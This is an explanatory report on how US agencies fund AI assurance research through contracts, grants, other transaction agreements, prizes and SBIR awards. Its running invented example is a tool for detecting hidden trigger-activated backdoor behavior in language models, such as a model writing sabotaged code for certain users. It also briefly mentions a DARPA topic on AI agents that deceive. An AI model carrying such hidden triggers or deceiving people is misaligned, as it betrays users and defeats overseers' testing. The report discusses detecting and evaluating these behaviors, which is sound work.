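# Other transaction agreements, SBIR awards and milestone contracts as ways for the US government to buy AI assurance research

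## How the US government pays for research, and what it buys when it buys AI assurance

The US government pays companies, universities and nonprofits for research that its own laboratories do not do. Some of that money now funds AI assurance research, which produces evidence, tools or methods for judging whether an AI system is safe, secure and reliable. An agency must choose a legal instrument before it can pay for this research. That choice largely determines who sets the goal, who bears the loss if the research fails, when the government pays and what it receives.

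The US government pays researchers in five main ways: procurement contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the standard rulebook for federal purchasing; grants; cooperative agreements; other transaction agreements (OTs), which are binding agreements outside those three categories; and prizes.

An invented case illustrates the differences. Six engineers form a company and propose a tool to detect hidden behavior in a language model, meaning behavior that appears only under some trigger, so ordinary testing tends to miss it. For instance, a model might write sound code for everyone except users who mention a particular company. The tool would flag signs of a trigger in the model's internal activity, but at the outset nobody knows whether it will work.

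### Five routes for the money

In 1978, Congress distinguished buying research from supporting it, based on the agency's purpose. Under the U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), an agency must use a procurement contract when it mainly wants property or services for the government's direct benefit or use. It must use a grant or cooperative agreement when it mainly wants to support or stimulate a public purpose authorized by law. The six engineers' tool could be funded either way. A defense office that wants to screen models before deploying them would be buying research, while a science agency that wants the whole field to get better at finding hidden behavior would be supporting it. Even then, an agency may use a procurement contract if it decides that one is appropriate in a specific instance.

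Under a Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) contract, the agency sets the goal in a work statement. Research fits this form awkwardly. The FAR's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025) acknowledges that most research contracts aim at objectives for which nobody can describe the work precisely in advance, and that some approaches "offer little or no early assurance of full success". The traditional solution is cost reimbursement, in which the government covers the contractor's costs and the contractor promises its best efforts, either for a fixed term or toward a defined task. The government carries most of the risk. If the engineers do the work and the tool detects nothing, the contractor still recovers its costs, and the agency gets a technical report as a permanent record. By default, the agency also gets broad rights in data that the contractor first produces under the contract.

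Under a fixed-price contract, the team promises a result for a set sum and covers the extra cost if the work takes longer than planned. In a middle form, the government pays a fixed amount for a stated level of effort on work that the parties can describe only in general terms.

An executive order of April 30, 2026 made fixed-price contracts the default for federal agencies. The head of the agency must now approve a written justification for large contracts of other types, but *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026) exempted research and development contracts from that step. Contracting officers may still reimburse costs when they cannot define the requirements well enough for a fixed price, but they must put their reasons on file. The council that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) proposed permanent new text for research contracts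 and contract types on September 18, 2026, without a date for the final version, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley. Nearly all agencies had adopted the interim text by then.

With a grant, the researcher usually proposes the specific goal within a theme that the agency has announced, and the agency does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. The grantee must make an honest effort and submit reports but need not deliver a working tool, so the public bears the cost of failure. Grantees generally draw money shortly before they spend it or claim it back soon after. Because the grant is meant to benefit the public, the government gets less for its own use than a purchaser would, though it does get a license to use any patentable invention from the work without paying again.

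A cooperative agreement serves the same purpose as a grant, except that both sides expect the agency to take a substantial part in the work. Agency scientists might give the engineers test models or help decide which triggers to look for. Payment and risk work as they do under a grant, but the two sides share the goal more closely. The agency's involvement can help a small AI assurance team a great deal, because the agency may have models, computing power or classified examples that six people could never get by themselves.

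OTs leave most of these questions to negotiation. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a study by Congress's audit office, describes the two sides as starting from a "blank sheet of paper". The government typically brings a problem and the performer proposes a solution. According to ARPA-H's *Comprehensive Other Transaction (OT) Training* (2025), a course from the federal agency for advanced health research, an agency can pay fixed sums or reimburse costs, and it can advance money to a small company without steady cash flow. It can also negotiate every intellectual property right from scratch, and use an OT either to buy something for itself or to support a public purpose. The six engineers might accept a lower price in return for keeping ownership of their code.

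This freedom has drawbacks for both sides. GAO warned that it can reduce the government's oversight of what contractors spend. The performer gives up some standard protections, including the statutory process for settling contract disputes. Only agencies with authority from Congress can sign OTs, and they must meet legal conditions, such as giving firms new to defense work a role in many Defense Department prototypes. Even so, the Defense Department's commitments through OTs for prototypes and production grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to GAO.

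In a prize competition, the government pays only after the work is done. Under the U.S. Code's *Prize competitions*, the agency publishes the subject, the rules of entry, the size of the prize and the basis for choosing a winner. It may not announce the competition until it has all the prize money in hand or committed in writing, so entrants need not worry about whether the money will be there. But the engineers would build their detector at their own expense, and they might get nothing if another team's detector did better. Even if they win, the government acquires no interest in their intellectual property without their written consent, although it may negotiate a license. An agency that wants to run the winning tool on its own models therefore has to arrange that separately.

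To win a cash prize, even in an "open" competition, a company must be incorporated in the United States and have its primary place of business there, and an individual must be a US citizen or permanent resident.

### A program and a payment method

Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) is a program, though it is often listed alongside contracts and OTs, which are legal instruments. It reserves a share of large agencies' budgets for outside research for small US firms and moves them through phases from feasibility study to later purchase. Each award still needs a legal instrument. The National Institutes of Health mostly uses grants for its SBIR firms and the Defense Department mostly uses contracts, while the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has also used OTs. An SBIR award alone therefore doesn't establish what rights the government has in a firm's code or which accounting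 rules the firm must follow.

Milestone payment is a payment method that several kinds of award can use. The parties agree on a result, a test and a sum, and the agency pays when the result passes the test. OTs use this method heavily. The FAR permits a similar method, called performance-based payments, in fixed-price contracts, and the general grant rules allow fixed-amount awards with a payment for each milestone.

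A milestone agreement can pay for effort or for results, and the choice affects how much of the research risk the government bears. ARPA-H advises its staff to define milestones around the effort needed to reach an event, such as a test, and to pay a performer that prepared fully even if the technology then fails. This leaves much of the risk with the government. An agreement that pays only if a detector finds nine out of ten triggers moves the risk to the performer.

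### What AI assurance research produces

The word "assurance" comes from accounting. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses it for evaluation that covers both what an AI system does and how people built it, at any point from design to deployment. The paper contrasts this with an audit, which usually comes after deployment and looks for violations. AI assurance research supplies the tests, tools and arguments that an assessor would use. A purchasing office has to think of this research as a set of products, because those are what it can write into an agreement.

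| Product | What a buyer can check on delivery | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: a set of test tasks with a scoring rule | Whether it runs, whether the answer key is right, whether repeated runs agree | Whether good scores predict good behavior outside the test |
| Red-team report: a record of deliberate attempts to make a system fail | Whether the reported failures recur when the buyer repeats the attempts | How many failures the testers missed |
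| Interpretability tool: software that explains a model's behavior from its internal workings | Whether it finds behavior that the buyer planted in a test model | Whether it finds behavior that nobody planted |
| Proof about a component: a mathematical demonstration that one part of a system has a stated property | Whether every step follows, which proof-checking software can confirm if the proof is in a suitable form | Whether the property and its assumptions match the system in use |
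| Monitoring system: software that watches a working AI system and raises alarms | Whether it catches staged incidents, and how often it raises false alarms on recorded activity | What it misses in service, and whether it still works after the model changes |

A proof comes closest to something a buyer can accept or reject on delivery. The buyer can check its reasoning but must still judge whether it is relevant, since a flawless proof about a filter is of little use if dangerous requests never pass through the filter. A red-team report is harder to assess. Its findings are easy to confirm, but a short report might mean that the system is safe or that the team made little effort.

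The engineers' detector illustrates the limits of inspection. The agency could take an open model, train twenty copies, plant a secret trigger in ten of them and use the tool to sort the copies. If the tool sorts nineteen correctly, the agency has solid evidence of how well it detects triggers of that kind. The test gives much weaker evidence about hidden behavior that arises by accident in ordinary training, because such behavior may look quite different inside the model and the agency has no known answers to check the tool against. When the tool finds nothing in a real model, the agency often cannot tell whether the model is clean or the tool has missed something.

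Procedures for assessing AI systems have the same problem. Kim and colleagues built an interview protocol, a rubric of good practice and a report template, then tried them on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency. They also interviewed six experts. They call the early evidence positive, but say that establishing the framework's practical value will take long-running and large-scale studies. A buyer could confirm in an afternoon that the rubric exists and that staff can follow it. Finding out whether it makes AI systems safer would be a separate research project, and would probably cost more than writing the rubric did.

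An agency that ties payment to an acceptance test therefore buys whatever the test measures. This arrangement suits the middle column of the table fairly well. For the right-hand column, the agency needs something else, such as continued access to the tool, the right to have a second team check it, or money for a later study.

### Three measures for comparing the routes

GAO reported that some newer firms found the Defense Department an unattractive customer because of intellectual property terms, the time it takes to award a contract and the need to set up an accounting system that only the government requires. These complaints correspond closely to three measures for comparing the routes.

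**Time to award** is the time from when a team submits its proposal to when both sides sign. A six-person team has to cover its payroll while it waits, and ARPA-H acknowledges that a start-up may raise venture capital more quickly and easily. The delay can also make AI research less useful, since a detector designed around one generation of models may face the next generation before the first payment arrives. ARPA-H cautions that OTs, despite their reputation for speed, do not guarantee a faster award.

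**Control over deliverables** means what the government may do with the results: inspect them, run them, alter them, share them with other agencies or publish them. This is unusually hard to settle for assurance research, because the agency needs to look inside the detector to trust it, while the engineers need to keep it valuable enough to sell. Publishing a test lets outside researchers check it, but also lets developers train their models to pass it.

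**Burden on small entrants** covers the cost of writing a proposal, the cost of complying with the terms and the cash a team must find before the government pays. The six engineers can't spread these costs over many awards as a large contractor can. Part of the burden may be shrinking. According to PubKGroup's *A Sweeping NDAA Change Could Strip Away Decades of Cost Rules*, a summary of Federal News Network reporting, a new defense law exempts nontraditional defense contractors from the FAR's cost principles and from supplying certified cost data. That should make an ordinary defense contract easier for a team like this one to take on, which weakens one of the older arguments for using an OT instead.

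## Other transaction agreements: the legal authority and how an award is made

The first OTs were NASA's Space Act Agreements. The 1958 law that created the agency authorized them, according to a timeline by ARPA-H, and the National Institutes of Health gained a similar power in 1972. Congress gave DARPA temporary authority to use OTs for research in 1989 and then, as GAO recounts, made the authority permanent and extended it to the whole Defense Department. Congress added authority for prototype projects in 1994 and for follow-on production in 2001.

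Congress has written a separate OT authority for each agency, so a rule that binds the Air Force may not bind NASA. The Defense Department's statutes are the most useful to know, because Congress gave the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence their OT powers by reference to them.

### Research, prototypes and production

The Defense Department signs research OTs under 10 U.S.C. 4021, which covers basic, applied and advanced research. ARPA-H lists two conditions, that the work should not duplicate other defense research and that the other parties should pay half the cost as far as practicable. Paying half might suit a chip maker developing a product it already plans to sell. It is a poor fit for the six engineers with their hidden-behavior detector, although "as far as practicable" allows officials to accept less. The U.S. Code also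 protects certain information that applicants submit from forced release under freedom-of-information requests for five years.

Prototype OTs have their own section, 10 U.S.C. 4022, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. It requires a project to be directly relevant to making Defense Department personnel more effective at their missions, or to improving systems, components or materials that the armed forces use or that the department proposes to acquire or develop. The section also allows production OTs, but only as a follow-on to a prototype.

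GAO found that the department committed $62.9 billion through prototype and production OTs from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2024, with $56.3 billion, or 90%, going to prototypes. GAO did not include research OTs in its study. OT spending has grown unevenly since fiscal 2016. It reached nearly $17 billion in 2021, including $3.4 billion for a COVID-19 vaccine, but GAO's yearly figures add up to about $12 billion for 2022.

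### Does assurance research count as a prototype?

The word "prototype" suggests a drone or a radio, but the statute uses it far more loosely. Since December 2022 it has defined a prototype project to include one that addresses any of the following:

- a proof of concept, model or process, including a business process
- reverse engineering to deal with obsolete parts
- a pilot or novel application of commercial technology for defense purposes
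- agile development, meaning software work in short repeated cycles
- the creation, design, development or demonstration of operational utility

The engineers' detector easily qualifies as a proof of concept. A new procedure for red-teaming a targeting aid could qualify as a process, and a trial of commercial evaluation software on a military system looks like a novel application of commercial technology. The case is weaker for a firm that runs an existing benchmark on ten models and reports the scores, which is closer to an ordinary service. An agency might still defend that work as a demonstration of operational utility if it would use the scores to decide whether a system was fit for a mission.

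For much AI safety work, the harder test is relevance. Suppose the engineers wanted to study how hidden behavior arises in language models generally, without a military system in mind. Even if they built software, they could struggle to show that the project was directly relevant to the department's personnel or systems. A research OT or a grant would suit it better. The same underlying science would probably pass if they proposed to screen a model that the Army was about to deploy.

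### Four ways to qualify

A prototype OT must also meet one of four conditions, and one is enough:

- At least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part to a significant extent.
- All the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors.
- Sources other than the federal government pay at least one third of the total cost.
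- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement, because it allows a business arrangement or an expansion of the supply base that would not be practical under a contract.

The six engineers meet the second condition because they are a small business. A university laboratory or an AI safety nonprofit could meet the first if it qualifies as a nonprofit research institution, and a large defense contractor could then take part alongside it. Whether a firm is "nontraditional" depends on whether it has recently been subject to full defense cost-accounting rules, not on its size. GAO classes Microsoft as nontraditional in its list of the top recipients of OT money.

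More firms may soon count as nontraditional, because fewer should fall under the full cost-accounting rules. GovWin's *Acquisition Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2026), a market analyst's guide to last year's defense authorization act, reports that the act raised one cost-accounting threshold from $50 million to $100 million and another from $2.5 million to $35 million.

Cost sharing mostly concerns established contractors that bid without such a partner. If the whole project costs $3 million, at least $1 million has to come from outside the federal government. A contractor generally cannot count money it spent before the agreement took effect, such as the computing bill for last year's experiments. The one exception is for costs incurred after negotiations began. Those can count if the responsible official determines in writing that the contractor incurred them in anticipation of the agreement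 and that doing so was appropriate to make the project succeed.

Large agreements need senior approval. Above $100 million, the head of the contracting activity must sign a written determination. Above $500 million, the senior procurement executive must make the determination instead. At DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Missile Defense Agency, the agency's director makes it at both levels. Congress also gets 30 days' notice of any agreement above $500 million. A project to build one evaluation tool would seldom cost close to $100 million.

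### From notice to signature

ARPA-H's training course sets out a general sequence for an OT award, and it can be followed with the engineers' detector.

The office starts with a need, such as screening language models for hidden triggers before deployment. It forms a team that includes a program manager, a lawyer and an agreements officer, who has the power to sign the agreement. The team then talks to companies and researchers about what is feasible. The FAR's rules on market research do not apply, so the team can do this at conferences, through demonstrations or over social media.

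Next the office publishes a notice, perhaps on SAM.gov, the government's site for contract opportunities. ARPA-H advises staff to describe the whole project in plain words, including any later phases, and to attach a draft agreement with sample milestones. It also advises them to remind proposers that everything is negotiable except a few true requirements. The notice does not have to specify how a detector should work.

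Agencies have wide freedom in how they choose whom to fund. They can ask for written proposals, videos or live pitches, or hold a hackathon in which teams try to find triggers in the same set of models. A hackathon suits assurance tools because the agency sees the tool work before it commits much money. Whatever the format, ARPA-H tells staff to announce the evaluation factors and stick to them. The paperwork can consist of just one consensus report from the evaluators and a separate memo recording the final decision.

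The two sides then negotiate the work, the milestones, the price and the rights in the results. No law prescribes a method for judging the price. ARPA-H teaches "value analysis", a way of judging whether the government gets at least a dollar of value for each dollar it spends, but concedes that the method is subjective. When both sides agree, the agreements officer signs.

An agency can also choose among teams over several phases. It might pay four teams for short design studies, then two of them to try their detectors on planted triggers, then one to build the full tool. ARPA-H points out that this keeps competitive pressure on the teams and lets the agency put off difficult terms, including intellectual property, as long as more than one team remains. It also warns that tracking several teams and renegotiating at each stage is too much work for a small project, and many assurance projects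 are small.

### Going through a consortium

The Defense Department awards many OTs through a consortium, a pool of companies, universities and nonprofits organized around a field of technology, so the engineers may never deal with the agency's notice directly. GAO found that consortia accounted for half of the department's commitments for prototype OTs from fiscal 2021 to 2024.

The government pays a management organization, typically a nonprofit, to run the consortium. The organization does market research, recruits members and sends them the government's requests for proposals. A small team therefore has to join the consortium before it can compete for that work. The government usually pays the winners through the management organization, which is why a handful of these organizations appear among the largest recipients of OT funds.

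Using a consortium saves the agency from building a new pool of bidders for each project, but it is less transparent to outsiders. ARPA-H, drawing on reports by GAO and inspectors general, lists inconsistent practices and a lack of transparency in the use of consortia among the known risks of OTs. Direct awards for prototypes have recently overtaken those made through consortia, totaling $9.1 billion in fiscal 2024 compared with $7.0 billion.

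### Which rules fall away

An OT is not subject to the FAR or the agency supplements to it. According to ARPA-H, OTs are also exempt from the law on certified cost and pricing data, the federal Cost Accounting Standards, and the usual statutes on inventions and contract disputes. The Competition in Contracting Act, which requires full and open competition for ordinary contracts, does not apply either. But the prototype statute still requires the Defense Department to use competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable".

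Much general law still applies to other transaction agreements. Officials cannot commit money that Congress has not appropriated, and a firm that lies to get paid can be held liable under the False Claims Act. The rules against leaking bid information also apply. ARPA-H's list also includes protections for human research subjects, which could matter for a red-teaming study that recruits members of the public to interact with a deceptive model.

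A prototype OT worth more than $5 million must normally let the head of GAO examine the participants' records for up to three years after the final payment. This requirement does not apply to a participant that signed no other agreement with government audit rights in the previous year, so a start-up on its first federal award would usually be exempt.

Losing bidders have fewer remedies than they would under a FAR contract, where they can ask GAO to review the award. ARPA-H describes GAO's jurisdiction over OTs as limited and lists the protest statute and the FAR's protest rules among the laws that do not apply. GAO will generally consider a timely complaint that an agency should not have used an OT, but not a complaint that it picked the wrong winner. GAO would be unlikely to help if evaluators misread the engineers' test results, for example. The agency faces less risk that a protest will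 delay the work.

### Production without a second competition

Under the statute, the department can award follow-on production work to the participants in a prototype project without competing it again if it selected them through competitive procedures and they successfully completed the project. The original request for proposals does not need to have mentioned production. The follow-on can be another OT or a standard FAR contract, and it does not have to meet the four conditions for prototypes again.

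Since December 2024, the statute has defined a follow-on production agreement as one to "produce, sustain, or otherwise implement" the results for continued or expanded use. That seems to cover running the engineers' detector across many offices and updating it as models change. The department may also provide a prototype to another contractor as government equipment, so it could have an AI developer run the detector on the developer's own models, if the agreement gave the department sufficient rights.

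The statute does not define successful completion. In a consortium, the department decides this for each project and can do so before the consortium's other work is finished. Success may be fairly plain for a missile part, but it is harder to judge for a detector that catches nine out of ten planted triggers and has never been tested on a real one, so the parties would be wise to define it in the agreement. An award above $100 million also needs a senior official's written finding that it is essential to critical national security objectives, with notice to Congress.

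The rule gives a small team a good reason to accept a modest first award. It also lets the department keep judging its AI systems with one firm's tool without testing newer rivals. Nobody knows how often prototypes lead to production, because the department does not systematically track the FAR contracts that follow them.

### Changes since 2025

In a March 2025 memo, the defense secretary told the department to use OTs by default for its software acquisition pathway, a process for delivering software quickly in repeated releases. According to ARPA-H, the memo also made commercial solutions openings the default way to invite proposals. In these openings, an agency describes a problem and companies offer commercial technology to solve it. An executive order of April 9, 2025 then directed the department to prefer commercial solutions and OTs more broadly. A 2017 law had already required the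 secretary to establish a preference for OTs in science, technology and prototyping programs.

Whether the March memo's default applies to assurance research depends on the product. It covers a monitoring system that a software program buys for daily use, if the program follows the software pathway, but probably not a study of whether interpretability methods can be trusted.

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, passed in December 2025, mostly changed the rules around OTs. Section 1823 lets the Defense Department use commercial solutions openings for any commercial product or service, where earlier law covered only "innovative" ones. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, a law firm's summary, explains that winners of a competitive opening can receive follow-on production contracts without further competition, although the department must still justify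 them. These follow-on awards can be OTs, according to Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026). A company with a finished evaluation product can therefore pursue a large sale without calling the product a prototype.

GovWin also counts the act's section 1831, on procurement for experimental purposes, as an expansion of OT use, but that power is in a separate statute. A copy of the U.S. Code checked on March 22, 2026 shows no amendment to the prototype section after December 2024, so the four conditions and the follow-on rule had not changed.

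In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) calls the fiscal 2027 bill's reforms more modest than the previous year's and reports that lawmakers worried the Pentagon was not using the flexibility it already had. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman’s Mark*, an early draft, would let officials base the financial structure of a prototype award mainly on performance, speed and fit with the department's needs, while allowing voluntary cost sharing. It would also regulate how consortium managers use the interest they earn on advance payments.

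None of this had become law by late July 2026. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on July 22, about a week after the Senate failed to take up its own version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, an undated summary of the defense spending bill, cites the measure by its Senate bill number, not as a public law.

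A separate bill, the Stop Secret Spending Act of 2025, would ensure that agencies report OTs on USAspending.gov, the public database of federal spending. It reached the House floor, according to the Congressional Record. The change would make it easier to find out what AI assurance work the government has bought through OTs.

### Civilian agencies, and the case of NIST

Outside the Defense Department, ARPA-H lists more than a dozen bodies that hold or have held OT authority. The ones most likely to matter for AI assurance are these:

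| Agency | What its OTs may fund | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | The agency's work in general | Few in the statute |
| Energy Department | Research, development and demonstration | Competitive selection on merit, and a written finding that a standard instrument is not feasible or appropriate |
| Department of Homeland Security | Research and prototypes | A pilot authority with an end date of September 30, 2024 |
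| ARPA-H | Health research | Written approval for each use, and competition as far as practicable |
| Director of National Intelligence | Research and prototypes | No agreement above $75 million |
| National Science Foundation | Basic science, engineering research and related education | Purposes set by its founding statute |

The Department of Homeland Security has the least secure authority. Its expiry date was September 2017 until a 2022 law changed it to 2024, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, and any new agreement after that date would need a further extension. NASA has the oldest authority but seems to lack the Defense Department's power to go straight from a prototype to a production contract. A set of legislative proposals published by GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, includes one to let NASA award follow-on contracts after OT prototypes.

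ARPA-H's list includes neither the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nor its parent, the Commerce Department. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main civilian office for testing AI models. The omission is not conclusive, because the list is a teaching aid and leaves out at least one narrow authority. The CHIPS Act allows Commerce to use OTs in its semiconductor programs, some of which NIST runs. But that authority is for microelectronics, and using it to red-team a language model would be hard to justify. CAISI therefore appears to have no OT authority of its own for AI testing.

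It can still work with companies in other ways, such as cooperative research and development agreements. These give industry access to a federal laboratory's technology and facilities, but the laboratory cannot use them to pay its partner. If CAISI wanted the engineers' detector built under an OT, it would probably need an agency with the authority to sign the agreement. ARPA-H lists projects cosponsored by two agencies as an accepted route to an award, so DARPA, for example, could sign and pay while CAISI's scientists designed the acceptance test.

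## SBIR: phases, money and the 2026 law

The Commerce Department appears to have no OT authority for AI testing, but it does run an SBIR program, as the law requires of every agency that spends at least $100 million a year on outside research. Each of these agencies must reserve at least 3.2% of that money for small US businesses. Congress created SBIR in 1982. *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists eleven participating agencies: the departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Defense, Education, Energy, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security and Transportation, plus the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and the National Science Foundation. Together they committed $4.4 billion to SBIR awards in fiscal 2022.

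The intelligence agencies might be natural buyers of AI assurance research, but they fall outside the program under the Small Business Administration's *Policy Directives*, which set the rules for all participants.

### Who can hold an award

An SBIR awardee must be a for-profit business. Cooley GO's *Nondilutive US Government Funding for Small Businesses Through SBIR Awards*, a law firm's guide for start-ups, also lists a place of business in the United States and no more than 500 employees, including those of affiliates. The regulation, eCFR's *What size and eligibility standards are applicable to the SBIR and STTR*, also requires more than half of the company to be directly owned and controlled by US citizens, permanent residents or small firms that they own. Some agencies also accept a company majority-owned by several venture capital, hedge or private equity funds, as long as no single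 fund holds more than half.

A nonprofit AI safety group therefore cannot hold an SBIR award. A subsidiary would not qualify either, because the nonprofit would own it. The group also could not do the main research as a subcontractor to a shell company, because the regulation disqualifies a firm that relies on a subcontractor for that work unless the subcontractor also meets the ownership rules.

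The exclusion fits the program's commercial purpose. SBA defines an innovation as something new or improved with "marketable potential" and lists private-sector sales among the program's goals. A monitoring system fits that definition well. A study of whether interpretability tools can be trusted might be worth more to the government but would have few paying customers.

Nonprofits can be partners in a sister program, Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR). Agencies with outside research budgets of $1 billion or more must reserve another 0.45% of those budgets for it. Six agencies do so: Agriculture, Defense, Energy, Health and Human Services, NASA and the National Science Foundation. The small company still holds the award, but it must work with a nonprofit research institution or a federally funded research center. *Congress Passes Small Business Research Reauthorization* (Zhang, 2026)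 puts the institution's required share at 30% of the research. An AI safety nonprofit could be the partner if it operates exclusively for scientific or educational purposes. STTR is much smaller than SBIR, with $662.3 million in awards in fiscal 2022.

### Three phases

Phase I pays for a feasibility study and Phase II for developing the idea, usually into a prototype. Awards are generally capped at $323,090 for Phase I and $2,153,927 for Phase II, including later modifications, according to OpenGrants' *What are SBIR and STTR grants?*, which takes the figures from the program's official website.

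Many agencies pay less. NASA's limits are $225,000 for Phase I and $1,275,000 for Phase II, even after a 50% increase that Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA shifts SBIR/STTR to BAA model with higher funding caps* (2026) reported in April. Granted AI's *SBIR & STTR Deadlines 2026* says Defense Department awards are typically $50,000 to $275,000 over 6 to 12 months for Phase I, and $750,000 to $1.8 million over about two years for Phase II. Because this is a vendor's guide, a firm should check the figures against the topic it is answering.

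Phase I lets agencies screen projects at low cost. It made up 65% of SBIR awards in fiscal 2019, but 78% of the money went to Phase II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs*.

A firm can sometimes skip Phase I. The direct-to-Phase-II route is for technology that has already been through a feasibility study outside the program, according to the *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Q&A* (2026) from AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation office. This suits AI research, where a team may have a working method before it talks to an agency. The 2026 law extended the route to the Energy Department, NASA and the STTR program. Granted AI reported that seven of the Air Force's 13 SBIR topics in the October 2026 defense release offered direct-to-Phase-II awards of $2 million.

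Phase III covers work that derives from, extends or completes an earlier SBIR project and is funded from outside the SBIR program. A company cannot apply for it. AFWERX describes Phase III as a "sole source authority", which lets a contracting officer buy directly from a firm based on its previous Phase I or Phase II award.

This goes further than the follow-on rule for OTs, which requires a successfully completed prototype project. Under SBIR, a Phase I award can be enough if the new work derives from it. The buyer can also be a different agency. According to AFWERX, the Defense Department can pay for Phase III work that builds on an Energy Department Phase I award.

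Agencies and their main contractors must also give Phase III awards to the company that developed the technology "to the greatest extent practicable", a rule quoted in *New SBIR/STTR Policy Enhances Phase III Sole Source Preference Requirements*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Limits on the government's rights in SBIR software strengthen that company's position. For an assurance tool, the drawback is the same as with an OT follow-on: newer rivals may go untested.

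AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counted 438 Phase III transitions worth $8.1 billion in fiscal 2025, or about $18 million each. The program's own 1,049 contracts that year averaged about $1.3 million. A few very large purchases could account for much of the Phase III total, so the Phase III average is a poor guide to a typical firm's prospects.

Regina Sims, who directs the Defense Department's SBIR program, says contracting officers have often been unfamiliar with Phase III or reluctant to use it. *Show Me The Quan!* (2026), a report by the trade outlet Autonomy Global on a briefing she gave in May, says the department will have a dedicated training course ready by 2027. The 2026 law requires similar training across the government and requires agencies to develop model contracts. It also requires the federal procurement database to identify Phase III contracts and link them to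 the earlier awards. That should make it possible to see how often SBIR research leads to a purchase, which nobody can yet do for prototype OTs.

### Who chooses the problem

The Defense Department does not accept unsolicited SBIR proposals, according to the Department of War's *Funding Overview*, and every proposal must respond to a published topic that is open when the firm submits.

In a conventional topic, the agency chooses the problem. For example, DARPA's *Active announcement topics* lists "Influence Benchmarks for AI Systems", which closed on October 21, 2026. DARPA wanted a testbed to evaluate how AI agents adapt, collaborate or deceive in a simulated marketplace. The six engineers with their hidden-behavior detector know a good deal about deceptive models, but they would have had to propose something other than their detector or wait for another topic. They might also have missed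 this one, because DARPA ran it through its Biological Technologies office.

In an open topic, the firm proposes both the problem and the solution. This can bring an agency ideas it did not know to ask for, since an Army office that has never heard of hidden triggers will not write a topic about them. But a firm that chooses its own problem may finish Phase II and find that no office wants the result. With a conventional topic, at least one office has already said what it needs, so the firm has a possible Phase III customer.

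Agencies use the word "open" loosely. The only topic DARPA labeled open in its 2026 list sought medical products that work for both soldiers and military dogs. The Air Force is replacing its traditional open topics, which accepted almost any technology, with "focused" topics, which describe a gap in the service's capabilities and let firms propose different ways to fill it. For AI assurance, a focused topic on finding unwanted behavior in models before deployment would allow both the engineers' detector and methods the Air Force hadn't considered.

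### The lapse of 2025–26

Congress has only renewed SBIR and STTR for a few years at a time, and their authority expired on September 30, 2025. Senator Joni Ernst, the Republican chair of the Senate Small Business Committee, would not support an extension without changes to favor smaller firms and counter Chinese espionage. Senator Ed Markey, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to extend the programs unchanged for a year while the senators negotiated. Zhang reports that the compromise dropped two of Ernst's main proposals, a $75 million lifetime cap on any company's SBIR awards and a 50% cut to STTR. The president signed the compromise on April 13, 2026.

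Agencies could not make new SBIR or STTR awards during the lapse, as Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) explains, and new solicitations stopped. DLA, the Defense Department's logistics agency, lists one batch of topics that the department previewed on September 3, 2025 but could not open for proposals until the day the reauthorization law was signed.

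Phase III purchases could continue because they use non-SBIR money, but this did little to help firms whose products were not ready to sell. Erin Neal, who represents SBIR firms in Washington, told Zhang in March that her clients were "running on fumes". Universities had trouble planning for staff and laboratories, and their partnerships with small firms suffered.

Some of the damage outlasted the lapse. The new law lets agencies carry SBIR money left over from fiscal 2026 into fiscal 2027, but AFWERX expected a provision in the defense spending law to significantly cut the Air Force's 2026 SBIR budget. AFWERX also could not promise contracts to firms it had selected in 2025 but not yet signed. Whether those firms got contracts depended on the budget and on whether the office behind the topic still needed the technology.

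### Strategic breakthrough awards

The U.S. Congress' *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (2026), Public Law 119-83, extends both programs to September 30, 2031. It also creates strategic breakthrough awards, which are much larger Phase II awards for technology close to regular use. An agency can give a company and its affiliates up to $30 million over no more than 48 months, in one award or a series that depends on development or production milestones. The agency must complete the contract within 90 days of receiving the proposal.

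To qualify, a company needs at least one earlier Phase II award and market research showing that its technology works as a solution. The statute requires a Phase II award, although Crowell & Moring's summary says that an earlier Phase I is enough.

The company must also match the award in full with new money obtained as a result of the award. This can be private capital, government funding from outside SBIR and STTR Phases I and II, or both. The Defense Department also requires that the technology be ready enough and meet a high-priority need, that a senior acquisition official commit to including it in the department's multiyear spending plan, and that at least 20% of the match come from other Defense Department funds.

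A full $30 million defense award would therefore need $30 million in matching money, at least $6 million of it from other defense programs. Sims, however, told companies that $30 million was the limit for the whole contract, with no more than $15 million from SBIR. The statute's wording supports the higher SBIR limit, since it lets an agency award up to $30 million from the breakthrough fund itself, but in practice a company would have to work with the department's interpretation.

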